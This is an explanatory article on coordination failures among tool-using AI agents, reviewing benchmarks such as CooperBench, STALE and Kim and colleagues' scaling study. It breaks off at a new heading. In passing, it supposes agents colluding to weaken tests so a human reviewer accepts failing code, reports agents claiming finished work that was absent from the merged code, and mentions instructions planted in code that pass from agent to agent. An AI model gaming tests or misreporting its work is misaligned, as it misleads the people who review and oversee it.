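# Coordination failures among AI agents that use tools: what recent benchmarks and experiments show

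## What counts as a coordination failure between AI agents?

An AI agent is a large language model that repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through a tool such as a web search or a command line, and reads the result before choosing again. A multi-agent system has two or more agents working on one task or in one environment. Developers build these systems to divide large jobs, run parts in parallel, or have one agent check another's work. A coordination failure occurs when a system fails because of how its agents' actions, messages or assumptions fit together, rather than because one agent was unable to do its part.

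Deliberately connected agents were still uncommon in mid-2026. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government. They had yet to see an organisation deliberately link agents across several business functions. Coding tools were the main exception, since some start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Agents also interact without anyone planning it, for instance when two employees' assistants edit the same document or calendar.

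### Agents, and four ways to join them

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a language model that does the reasoning, a set of tool calls, a memory, and a decision function π that chooses the next action from the history so far. At step *t*, the agent has history h_t and takes the action α_t = π(h_t). The environment returns an observation o_t, and the agent appends the pair (α_t, o_t) to its history to form h_{t+1}. Once the history outgrows the model's context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once, part of the history drops out.

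The most important property of *h* for coordination is that it is private. Two agents may run the same model on the same instructions and still have different histories after a single step, because their tools returned different results. Information about what agent A has read or changed reaches agent B only if A sends it or B checks. The full record of a run, with every message, tool call and tool result, is its trace, and researchers usually start there when investigating why a system failed.

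Kim and colleagues compare four topologies, or patterns of which agents can message which. In an independent system, workers never see one another's work, and each passes its output to an aggregator. The aggregator that Kim and colleagues test only joins the outputs together, without comparing them or taking a vote. In a centralised system, an orchestrator agent divides the task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results, and the workers exchange messages only with the orchestrator. In a decentralised system, every agent can message every other, and the group settles on an answer through rounds of discussion. A hybrid system has an orchestrator but also allows some messages between workers. A centralised system with four workers has four communication channels, while a decentralised system has six with four agents and twenty-eight with eight.

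Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, uses the orchestrator arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), the main agent sends subagents to search a large codebase, and each subagent works in its own context window and returns a summary of what it found. The summaries keep the orchestrator's context free for the main task, but important details often go missing after several such handoffs.

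Agents can be linked without exchanging messages. Anthropic also describes agents that coordinate only through a shared database or file system, and teams of long-lived workers on one codebase, where two workers may edit the same file without messaging each other. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent can affect another as a link. That seems the better rule, because a topology based only on messages would show no connection between two agents that are overwriting each other's files.

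### Two features and one function

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of paired coding tasks, includes a small example of a coordination failure. Jinja2 is a software library that fills in templates, and its `groupby` function sorts a list into groups, such as users by city. Agent A had to add an option, `case_sensitive`, that decides whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities. The option's default had to be False to match how the library already sorts. Agent B had to add an option, `reverse`, that puts the groups in descending order.

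A programmer could write and test either feature without the other. But both options belong in the function's signature (the list of inputs it accepts), and the agents worked on separate copies of the code. Git, which merges such copies, reports a conflict when both copies have changes to the same block of lines.

The two agents exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about line numbers and who would edit where. Agent A stated the intended default for `case_sensitive`, but agent B never confirmed it. B later put both options into its own copy to keep the merge clean, then told A that `case_sensitive` defaulted to True. Neither agent inspected the other's code, and the combined work failed, though one sentence about the default value would have prevented the failure.

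This is why it helps to distinguish communication from coordination. Kim and colleagues use "communication" to mean passing messages and "coordination" to mean strategically directing what the agents do. A and B communicated at great length and agreed on where to edit, which Khatua and colleagues call spatial coordination, but they did not agree on what to build, which is semantic coordination. Agents can also coordinate without communicating, as drivers do when they all keep to the left.

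*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that agents with the same goal and a working channel can, in principle, coordinate easily if one announces its plan and the others follow. It is still hard for them to know when they need to coordinate, and about what. Both agents had recognised that they needed to settle the line numbers, but the default value looked like a detail of A's own job until B copied it.

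### What the term leaves out

If B's `reverse` option had put the groups in the wrong order even when B ran it alone, the Jinja2 case would have been a failure of skill rather than coordination, because no message from A would have helped.

In practice, the evidence for a coordination failure is rarely clear. Khatua and colleagues label a failure as coordination-related only when the agents' conversation shows the breakdown. If the evidence is only in the code or error report, they attribute the failure to implementation. This conservative rule probably undercounts cases in which two agents made different assumptions without discussing them. They also interpret the rule broadly in one of their examples, where two agents sent no messages and produced modules that could not load together. To call this a coordination failure, they had to treat the lack of messages as evidence from the conversation.

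Other researchers define coordination failures differently. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) labels traces of debates among models, and its coordination category includes every case where the roles, the moderator, the turn-taking or the protocol caused or amplified the failure. Of the 1,702 traces in that category, 1,379 involved a failure of the moderator or hierarchy, which includes cases where the moderator chose the wrong answer even though the debaters had supplied better signals. Those cases could equally be attributed to the moderator's lack of skill. Percentages of "coordination failures" from two studies therefore can't be compared without checking how each study defines the term.

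Researchers can easily produce the opposite case, in which every agent is competent but the group still fails. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5 on different driving rules. One learned to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and the other by moving left, as in India. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The result shows that individual competence is not enough to prevent coordination failures. It doesn't show how often they happen, because GPT-3.5 is long superseded and the experimenters chose the two conventions to clash.

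An outside attack differs from a coordination failure in its cause. If a stranger had planted a comment in the Jinja2 code telling agents to set the default to True, A and B might have behaved just as they did, but the stranger would have caused the failure. Hammond and colleagues treat such threats separately, under multi-agent security. The distinction is less clear when a planted instruction passes from one agent to the next, because an honest mistake spreads the same way. Reid and colleagues put both under "propagation and contagion" and reserve "miscoordination" for misread messages and botched handoffs. Under the definition given at the start, uncritically passing on an honest mistake is also a coordination failure.

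Coordination failure, in the broad sense used above, covers miscoordination and conflict but not collusion, in which agents coordinate successfully against someone else's interest. For example, A and B would be colluding if they could not get the merged program to pass and agreed to weaken the tests so that a human reviewer would accept it. Hammond and colleagues use "collusion" for settings where people want the agents to compete, such as markets. They divide the remaining failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination occurs when the goals are identical, and conflict occurs when the goals differ and the agents end up with an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none.

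### Solo baselines and matched compute

Traces settle one run at a time. A second way to separate coordination from skill is to give the entire job to one agent. The result is the solo baseline, and for A and B it would be the success rate of a single agent that has to add both options. The coordination gap is the difference on the same work:

coordination gap = Solo − Coop

where Coop is the team's success rate. If one agent completes 50 of 100 such tasks and a pair completes 30, the gap is 20 points. It is also 20 points if the rates are 80 and 60. Khatua and colleagues point out that the weaker pair has lost 40% of what the solo agent could do and the stronger pair only 25%, and for that reason they report the share retained (here 0.60 and 0.75) alongside the gap.

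Even then, the gap has more than one cause. In CooperBench, a solo agent reads both feature descriptions, while each member of a pair reads only its own, so part of any gap comes from splitting the information. Computation can also differ when the workload is equal, because two agents can make twice as many model calls as one and also use tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on each other's messages.

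A matched-compute comparison gives a single agent and a team the same total compute. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) notes that a fixed budget can either make one agent stronger or run many agents in parallel. The quantity to hold equal is less obvious. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six candidates: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools. No design can equalise all six at once.

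Studies that claim a fair comparison between a single agent and a team may have equalised different things. Kim and colleagues give both the same maximum total number of iterations, so each team member gets fewer steps than the solo agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes this as approximate matching. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) fixes the number of tokens spent on intermediate reasoning, and finds that one agent equals or beats a team on questions that require several linked inferences. It tested Qwen3, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5.

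The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recalculates results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025 for 14 pairings of model and benchmark. A debate among five agents averaged 71.5% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for a single run. But a majority vote over the five agents' answers from before the debate reached 74.7%, even though the debate used those same answers plus a further round.

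Comparing a team with a baseline can still be conclusive when their budgets differ, depending on which budget is larger. If a baseline with a smaller budget does at least as well as the team, then coordination produced no gain over the best that agents working alone could achieve. The team deserves credit for a gain over a baseline only if that baseline had at least as large a budget.

### Why agents cannot simply vote

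Voting works well on questions with one right answer. If three agents answer independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 78% of the time, because two correct answers outvote one wrong one. The assumption most likely to fail is independence. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 models, by a different Kim and colleagues, in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong.

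Even an ideal vote would be useless for the `groupby` function, because A and B produced two parts of one program rather than two attempts at the same answer.

Kim and colleagues call a task "agentic" only if later actions depend on earlier observations, important parts of the state stay hidden until an agent queries them, and the agent has to revise its plan as feedback arrives. An early mistake in such a task affects every later step, so errors tend to carry forward instead of being cancelled by a vote. Exam-style question sets have none of these properties, but Kim and colleagues complain that most evaluations of multi-agent systems had relied on them. Applying results from those question sets, including the debate figures above, to agents with tools would require further evidence.

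The partial view of the state matters most for coordination. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when agents all have the same relevant evidence, their messages cannot add information about the answer, although the extra computation may still improve the answer. Agents whose tools return different results have information to share, but they can fail to share it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an earlier Gradient Institute report, describes how duplicated work and gaps in coverage arise even when every agent behaves rationally given what it knows.

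### How realistic the tests are

"Realistic" can mean that the work resembles what people do for a living, or that the agents' actions have effects outside the test. CooperBench uses twelve open-source libraries, and one of the six benchmarks in Kim and colleagues consists of GitHub issues, so both are realistic in the first sense. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) is realistic in the second sense because its agents worked on live machines. Researchers gave them email accounts, a chat server shared with people and sometimes with other agents, and unrestricted command-line access, in some cases with administrator rights.

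Simulated offices come lower on the scale. WorkBench, another of the six benchmarks, gives agents common business tasks with a clear pass or fail, and none of their actions reach a real customer. Games and stylised worlds are at the bottom. In PlanCraft, for example, agents craft objects in Minecraft, and in GovSim they share a simulated lake and can fish it empty.

A study can rank high on this scale and still provide weak evidence. Khatua and colleagues wrote many of the CooperBench features themselves and chose features that overlap, so the code is real but the frequency of conflict is artificial. An open-ended run on live machines is hard to repeat with one agent instead of six, so it has no solo baseline. Games can be restarted identically as often as the budget permits, but many PlanCraft tasks take only a few steps, which leaves little work to divide among agents.

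## What happens when agents write software together?

Software suits the study of coordination because tests can show whether the combined work runs. The Jinja2 failure comes from CooperBench, which Khatua and colleagues at Stanford and SAP published in January 2026. Its 652 tasks draw on 12 open-source repositories in four programming languages. The researchers started from 34 pull requests (proposed code changes) and built around each one a pool of features that could all coexist in one program. Each pair of features in a pool makes one task. The features are small, and the researchers' own solutions change 52 lines on average, usually in one or two files. In 77.3% of the tasks, the researchers' solutions to the two features conflict with each other.

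Each agent receives a description of one feature, a virtual machine with its own copy of the code, and a limit of 100 actions. It can edit files, run commands and send messages, which appear in its partner's prompt at the partner's next step. Neither agent can see the other's copy. When both have finished, the evaluation merges their changes and runs both features' tests on the result. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes both sets of tests, regardless of which agent wrote which part.

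The evaluation merges the agents' code leniently. It first tries Git's ordinary merge. If that doesn't produce a program that passes, it tries a "union" merge, which keeps both agents' lines wherever they conflict. After that, a small model trained for the purpose tries to fix any remaining problems. Agents therefore don't fail merely because they indent their code differently.

### How much a pair loses

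Khatua and colleagues ran five models on the tasks, once with one agent building both features and once with a pair.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues report that the two leading models achieve about 25% in pairs, roughly half the solo rate. The paper's abstract gives the average drop as 30%, but the counts don't support that figure. Across the five models, solo agents completed 1,039 tasks and pairs completed 558, which is 46% fewer and a pooled gap of about 15 percentage points. Averaging the five drops in the table gives 43%, and the researchers' own calculation, which weights every difficulty level equally, gives 41%. In the abstract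 for COLM, a language-modelling conference held in October 2026, they changed the wording to "at least 30%", which is consistent with the data. The senior author, Diyi Yang, said in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) that the best agents lose nearly half their capability when they share work, which is closer to the results in the table.

The gap between solo agents and pairs is widest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that easy tasks leave agents with effort to spare for coordination, while harder ones don't. But part of the pattern follows from how they define difficulty, which is the share of models whose solo agent failed the task. On the hardest tasks no solo agent succeeded, so pairs could not do worse. The narrow gap on easy tasks is therefore more informative than the narrow gap on the hardest ones.

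The COLM version adds two checks on how much of the loss is due to coordination. One looks only at tasks where each agent could build its own feature when working alone. The best models still failed about half of these tasks when working in pairs, so the features' difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since an agent that builds a feature correctly once won't necessarily do so again.

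In the other check, human developers worked in pairs under the same constraints. They solved nine tasks in ten, compared with three in ten for the agents. This shows that splitting the tasks between two parties who can't see each other's code didn't make them impossible. But the humans may also have been better programmers, so teamwork may not explain the entire difference.

### Agreeing where to edit

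The researchers also ran the pairs with messaging switched off, which barely changed their success rate. GPT-5 pairs passed 27.9% of tasks either way. Averaged over the five models, the rate was 17.6% without messages and 17.1% with them, even though some agents used up to a fifth of their steps to communicate.

Messages reduced merge conflicts for most models. If only Git's ordinary merge counted, GPT-5 pairs would have passed 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without. With the union merge, the rates were 26.6% and 26.7%. In effect, the GPT-5 agents' messages had prevented conflicts that the union merge could fix automatically.

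Fewer conflicts therefore didn't lead to more working programs. Khatua and colleagues attribute this to agents agreeing on where to edit but neglecting what the code must do, as in the Jinja2 case. A clean merge can hide the problem. In a task from the Outlines library, agent A added functions for registering text filters, while agent B rewrote a class in the same file. B predicted that the changes would combine cleanly, and Git reported no conflicts. But B's rewrite had replaced the region that contained A's functions, and the merged program crashed when it tried to import one of them.

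The instructions may have contributed to this imbalance. The prompt required agents to prevent merge conflicts and asked them to divide shared files by exact line ranges and share their approach early. It didn't tell them to agree on names, default values or behaviour. An agent that followed it closely would produce a conversation much like the one in the Jinja2 case. These agents didn't settle those details unprompted, which is still a weakness in a collaborator, but the experiment can't show that they are unable to.

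*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) provides independent evidence of this with STALE, a benchmark that runs the same patches against the same tests, first separately and then together. It also compares agents that cannot see the other agent's change with agents that can see it once it is complete. In tasks built around 12 helper functions in Django, a web framework, the patches interfered with each other in 97% of combinations. These tasks isolate one cause of failure, the stale interface, in which one agent changes how a function works while another writes code for the old version. An oracle message, containing what a perfectly informed partner would send, fixed 82% of the failures.

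The difference between that result and CooperBench, where messages didn't help, can be explained by who wrote the messages. Oracle messages are written to include the relevant fact, but CooperBench agents had to work out which fact was relevant, and in the Jinja2 case they never confirmed it. Messages can therefore carry enough information to prevent many of these failures, but it is difficult to choose what to send.

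The tasks were built to produce interference, so the 97% figure doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary development. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* examined pairs of real pull requests and found that unresolved interactions rarely remain in reviewed project histories. Reviewers may catch these problems before they enter the record, or the problems may be uncommon. Telling which is true would require data from before review.

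### What goes wrong in the failed runs

Khatua and colleagues listed ten symptoms of failure and used GPT-5 to label every failed run by a pair of agents. Human experts labelled 50 of those runs and agreed with GPT-5 on 48.

| Symptom | Share | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Work overlap | 33.2% | Both agents build the same thing, and one version overwrites details of the other |
| Divergent architecture | 29.7% | The agents make incompatible design decisions, sometimes behind a clean merge |
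| Repetition | 14.7% | Status messages repeat what the partner already knows |
| Unresponsiveness | 8.7% | An agent leaves a direct question or request unanswered |
| Unverifiable claims | 4.3% | An agent reports a change that its partner has no means of checking |
| Broken commitment | 3.7% | An agent reports finished work that is absent from the merged code |
| Dependency access | 1.7% | Parts of the program fail to load together, and neither agent had raised the risk |
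| Placeholder misuse | 1.5% | An agent departs from an agreed way of connecting the two parts |
| Parameter flow | 1.3% | An agent writes code for an interface that its partner is changing |
| Timing dependency | 1.1% | The agents agree on an order of operations that the merged code doesn't keep |

In one example of overlapping work, agent A had to write a pattern that recognised a GUID, a standard kind of identifier, inside curly braces. It warned agent B in capital letters that there would be a conflict if B added the GUID code to its own copy. B replied that it would add the complete section, including A's part. The merged program kept B's version of the pattern, which lacked the braces, and A's tests failed.

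It is less clear that repetition and unresponsiveness caused the failures in which they appear, because they describe the agents' conversation, whereas the two most common symptoms describe the resulting code. An agent can send the same update four times but fail because of a wrong default value. A separate check of the conversations found repetition in as many as 37% of one model's conversations, and ignored or dodged questions in as many as 21%, so both are common enough to appear in many runs that failed for another reason.

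To find the causes, the researchers read 50 failed runs by hand. They attributed 42% to failures of expectation, in which one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. Another 32% were failures of commitment, in which an agent didn't do what it had promised. In one of these runs, an agent promised to add a bypass check at particular lines and later reported it complete, but the code was missing after the merge. The remaining 26% were failures of communication, such as when an agent asked which approach its partner preferred and never got an answer.

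These percentages amount to 21, 16 and 13 of the 50 runs sampled. The 95% confidence interval is about 29% to 56% for the expectation share and about 16% to 40% for the communication share, so the ranking could easily change in another sample. The hand reading does establish that many pairs failed after the relevant information had arrived, which fits with the finding that opening a message channel didn't help.

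Khatua and colleagues suggest a reason for the expectation failures, which they call the trust paradox. Developers train models to be wary of claims they can't check, because users may try to mislead them. But agents working on separate copies of the code can check little of what their partners tell them. If one agent reports that it has added a function at line 50, the other may look in its own copy, find nothing there and continue as if the function didn't exist.

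CooperBench doesn't test the hypothesis that caution learned in training makes agents reluctant to trust their partners. The commitment failures are partly evidence against it, since the partner in the bypass case believed the false report and built on it. A general reluctance to trust would instead lead agents to doubt true reports. Agents may give a partner's report too little weight in some runs and too much in others, but then caution learned in training would explain only part of the problem.

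Some pairs did coordinate well. In one task, two agents each had to add a new class to the same library, and both classes needed an entry in a shared file. One agent proposed two ways to divide the work, each specifying who would write which class and who would handle the shared file, and asked its partner to choose. Other successful pairs gave each agent a named part of the task, or reserved exact line ranges and confirmed them. Such behaviour was rare and appeared mostly in runs that succeeded. The prompt asked for line ranges but didn't tell agents to negotiate or divide roles in these ways.

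### Three and four agents

In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks from three task sets, Khatua and colleagues found that success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. They see this as further support for the "curse of coordination", their name for the drop in performance when agents share work.

Some of the fall may have occurred because larger groups had more features to deliver, and so more ways to fail even if coordination got no harder. In CooperBench each agent has its own feature to build, and the experiment kept the cooperative setting fixed, so a group of three presumably had three features to deliver and a group of four had four, though the paper doesn't state this outright.

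If each feature passes independently with probability *q*, a pair succeeds with probability *q*², and *q*² = 0.686 gives *q* ≈ 0.828. The predicted success rates are then *q*³ ≈ 57% for three agents and *q*⁴ ≈ 47% for four. The observed rates are lower by about 10 and 17 points. Under this assumption, the extra features account for a little over half of the total fall from two agents to four, and greater difficulty of coordination might explain the rest.

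A more pessimistic assumption is that failures arise between pairs of agents. Two agents form one pair, three agents form three pairs, and four agents form six. If each pair independently avoided failure 68.6% of the time, success would be 0.686³ ≈ 32% with three agents and 0.686⁶ ≈ 10% with four. The observed figures lie between the two predictions. Adding agents seems to have reduced success more than the extra features alone would, but much less than if each new pair carried the full risk of the first.

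The data are too limited to support a firmer conclusion. With 46 tasks, each rate has a margin of error of about 13 or 14 points, which is large enough to account for the shortfall for three agents. None of the three percentages equals a whole number of successes out of 46, so they can't all come from a single run of the same tasks. The pairs' 68.6% is also more than double what any model's pairs achieved on the full benchmark, which suggests that the three task sets were unusually easy.

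### CooperBench with newer models

Newer models have since replaced all five in the January study. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rescored runs that the CooperBench team later released for GPT-5.5. Solo agents completed 55.5% of the 652 tasks and pairs completed 50.5%, which is 91% of the solo rate. In January, GPT-5 pairs reached 58% of GPT-5's solo rate. But the GPT-5.5 pairs could also share code through Git, so the improvement might come from the model, the additional channel or both.

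A third arrangement, a team with a lead agent whose members shared a task list and a scratchpad, completed 61.8%, more than the solo agent. This is good evidence that the curse of coordination isn't a general law. It doesn't yet show that the team used resources better, because a team can use more computation than one agent.

The results for Claude Opus 4.6 are less encouraging. In a same-model comparison by Du and colleagues, it completed 26 of 47 tasks alone but only 13 as a pair. The sample is small, but the drop is too large to dismiss as noise and is consistent with the January results. Not all newer models, then, have closed the gap. Shared access to the code doesn't guarantee a fix either, since the COLM version of CooperBench lists difficulty with version control tools among the agents' main failings.

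Du and colleagues also checked the benchmark and judged 183 of the 652 tasks flawed, because the tests required something that the feature descriptions left out, left unclear or contradicted. For example, one description in the Tiktoken library named an option `compress`, but the test called it `compression`. A task in Click, a library for command-line programs, required the exact error text "Editing failed", which the agents weren't given. Just 38 such problems affected 183 tasks because the same feature appears in many pairs. A few problems involved features that contradicted each other, even though Khatua and colleagues had built a joint solution for every pool to rule this out.

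These flaws hide part of the coordination gap. Subtracting the published totals shows that the GPT-5.5 solo agent passed 51 of the 183 flawed tasks and the pair passed 52. On the other 469 tasks, the solo agent passed 311 and the pair passed 277. The gap is 5 points over the whole benchmark but 7 points without the flawed tasks. Unfair tests fail a solo agent as readily as a pair, so they lower both pass rates. The January figures probably understate the gap for the same reason, and GPT-5 may have labelled some runs as coordination failures when a faulty test caused the failure.

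Du and colleagues had a stake in the audit's outcome because they were also running their own system, Relic, on the benchmark. The exclusions move Relic from about level with the led team to nearly five points ahead of it. This matters less for the question of whether pairs fall behind solo agents, because pairs, solo agents and led teams rank in the same order whether one excludes all 183 tasks, only the 111 clearest cases, or none.

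### Swarms that build a game

CooperBench tasks involve small features and end after at most 100 actions per agent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes much larger groups working on an open-ended project. Each swarm of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository.

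The researchers tried three prompts. The basic one told agents to form teams and work together. Another prescribed the types of team, such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing. The third made one agent the chief executive and told later agents to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference. Under all three, the agents produced poor games that didn't run at human speed, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn.

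Since the finished games told them little, the researchers measured how the agents worked. One metric is the fraction of pull requests that the swarm had merged into the main version of the code by the end. The other is code sharing, which measures how far agents worked in the same files. If an agent wrote a proportion *p* of a file, then 1 − *p* is the proportion that others wrote. The agent's score averages 1 − *p* over its files, giving each file the weight *p*:

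code sharing = Σ *p*(1 − *p*) / Σ *p*

An agent scores zero if it never touched a file that another agent worked on, and near one if it mostly made small contributions to other agents' files. An agent that wrote all of one file and a fifth of another would score (1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 1.2, or about 0.13. Anthropic reports the median agent's score for each swarm.

The five Claude models behaved differently. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest, worked in the same files but merged little of what they wrote, and the fraction they merged fell steeply as the swarms grew. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and left most of them unmerged. Requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but largely because their agents shared little code. The median agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files.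 Only Sonnet 5, the newest, combined a high merged fraction with relatively high code sharing, though sharing was low for every model in absolute terms.

In one software project that Du and colleagues examined closely, agents also finished work that they never combined. A team of eight agents with assigned roles accepted 168 patches but merged only two pull requests, so counting individual contributions would have made the team look productive.

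Anthropic treats the behaviour of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview as a failure to work together, which may be too harsh. Human teams often assign each module to an owner, and Khatua and colleagues count a clear division of files or line ranges among the habits of successful pairs. Whether avoidance is sensible depends on the project. It would not have worked in CooperBench, where the researchers chose overlapping features, but agents building a new game can design parts that barely overlap.

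Agents can also break each other's code when code sharing is low. The metric measures who wrote which lines in a file, so it misses cases where one agent changes a function that another agent's separate file depends on. STALE tests for that kind of failure. The merged fraction can miss failures too, because a swarm can merge a change that makes the game worse. Sonnet 5's agents could edit common files and get their changes accepted, which the older models mostly couldn't, but these results don't show that the agents agreed on what they were building.

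In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) with the same name, `mvp-game-loop`. The agents' histories are nearly identical at the start of a run, so they are most likely to duplicate each other's choices then, which is also when a project most needs them to divide the work.

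The smallest swarm in Anthropic's experiment had ten agents, so there is no single-agent baseline. The experiment compares the working habits of different models, but it doesn't show whether one Sonnet 5 agent with the same total computation would have built a better game than eighty agents did.

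## When does adding agents help, and when does it harm?

Anthropic's game experiment had no single-agent baseline, but Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT included one in a study released in December 2025 and revised in April 2026. On six benchmarks, they compared a single agent with independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams, generally with three workers each. They used nine models, all since superseded: three versions of GPT-5, three Gemini models up to 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. Anthropic retired Sonnet 3.7 before they could test it on the last two benchmarks, so the study covers 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark.

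The table gives success rates averaged over the models. Rates with "about" follow from the published relative changes.

| Benchmark | Tools | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 5 | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralised | about 55%, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 3 | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralised | about 21%, independent |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 16 | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralised | about 56%, independent |
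| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 2 | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | 27.8%, centralised |
| SWE-bench Verified (GitHub issues) | 7 | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | 44.4%, independent |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 4 | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | 17.0%, independent |

On financial analysis, an orchestrator with workers scored 28 percentage points higher than a single agent (a relative gain of 80.8%). On PlanCraft, independent agents scored 40 points lower than a single agent (a relative loss of 70%). Across all benchmarks and team designs, the average relative change was −0.3%, so there is no general answer to whether teams help.

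### Why finance divides and crafting doesn't

Each Finance Agent question takes a human expert 15 to 30 minutes. In one trace that Kim and colleagues summarise, a single agent searched for news of a merger, looked at company filings, and then spent five more turns going from source to source without covering enough of them. In the centralised team, one worker took news and regulation, another took the filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. None of them had to wait for another's results before starting, and the orchestrator combined their findings afterwards.

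In PlanCraft, a single agent can make a diorite wall in three turns. It looks up the recipe (six blocks in a two-by-three pattern), moves the blocks onto the crafting grid and crafts the wall. The centralised team assigned the recipe to one worker, an inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third. But the lookup is instantaneous and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third worker did anything useful. An orchestrator that gave the whole wall to one worker would have avoided most of the overhead, so the loss reflects poor delegation as well as the nature of the task.

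These traces help explain the difference, but they don't offer a way to measure it in advance. Kim and colleagues give each benchmark a complexity score between 0 and 1, and report that teams stop helping above about 0.40. But Finance Agent, where teams gained the most, scores 0.407, and PlanCraft, where they lost the most, scores 0.419, so both are just above the threshold. The score is also based partly on how much teams lost on the benchmark, so it can hardly be an independent predictor. Deciding whether a task divides well still requires judging which steps need the results of earlier ones.

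Independent teams did worst on five of the six benchmarks. They didn't vote on or compare their answers at the end, so a correct answer could end up beside two wrong ones. Errors also spread most in these teams, by the researchers' measure. The teams might have done considerably better with an aggregator that selected the best output.

### The cost of talking

A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task. Independent teams averaged 11.4, decentralised teams 26.1, centralised teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. Kim and colleagues express the difference as overhead:

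overhead = (team turns − solo turns) / solo turns

Centralised teams took 285% more turns than single agents (27.7 compared with 7.2), and hybrid teams took 515% more. Average success across all six benchmarks was similar despite the extra turns, at 46.6% for single agents, 47.7% for decentralised teams, 46.3% for centralised teams and 45.2% for hybrid teams.

Kim and colleagues argue that under a fixed budget, agents that use tokens on messages have fewer left for the task. This explanation depends on teams and single agents having equal budgets, and the paper is inconsistent on that point. According to the main text, they had the same total number of iterations and the same average number of reasoning tokens. But in the appendix, the limit for a single agent is 10 iterations, while the three workers in a centralised team could each use 3 iterations in each of 5 rounds, or 45 in total. Centralised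 teams also had nearly the same success rate as single agents but about a third as many successes per token, so they must have used about three times as many tokens.

The teams therefore probably had more computation available. This makes the PlanCraft result stronger evidence against teams, since they did worse despite the extra computation. It also makes the finance result harder to interpret, because a single agent with 45 iterations might have covered more sources too. The gain is large enough that teamwork may well account for much of it, but we can't tell how much from this experiment.

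Overhead rises faster than the number of agents. The researchers fit total turns to 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724, where *n* is the number of agents, which gives about 157 turns for ten agents. They infer that beyond three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves too little for each one. However, they fit the curve to architecture averages with at most four agents. In a separate test with up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, so the limit evidently isn't the same for every model.

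Mixing strong and weak models didn't remove the performance loss either. On BrowseComp-Plus, centralised mixed teams averaged 12.6 points below teams using only the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams averaged 2 points above, a difference too small to mean much.

### Do more tools make teams worse?

Kim and colleagues also report that using a team hurts performance more on tasks with many tools. They suggest that splitting a budget among agents leaves each one too little capacity to manage so many tools.

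The benchmark results give little support to the idea that adding agents does more harm when there are more tools. WorkBench has 16 tools, by far the most, yet decentralised teams did slightly better there than single agents. PlanCraft has only four tools, and teams had their heaviest losses there. The researchers attribute the centralised teams' loss on Terminal-Bench to the benchmark having too few tools to justify an orchestrator.

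Their statistical evidence comes from a regression, an equation that estimates how success varies with several factors. One term, the number of tools multiplied by efficiency, has a coefficient of −0.096. Efficiency is the success rate divided by the number of turns relative to a single agent. Single agents are the most efficient systems in the study, so the negative coefficient implies that they do worse relative to the other systems as the number of tools grows, which is the opposite of the stated finding.

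The number of tools also varies only between benchmarks, so the 260 configurations include only six different tool counts. When the researchers account for this, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect) rises from 0.002 to 0.205. The tool penalty is a reasonable hypothesis, but this study doesn't establish it.

### The 45% threshold

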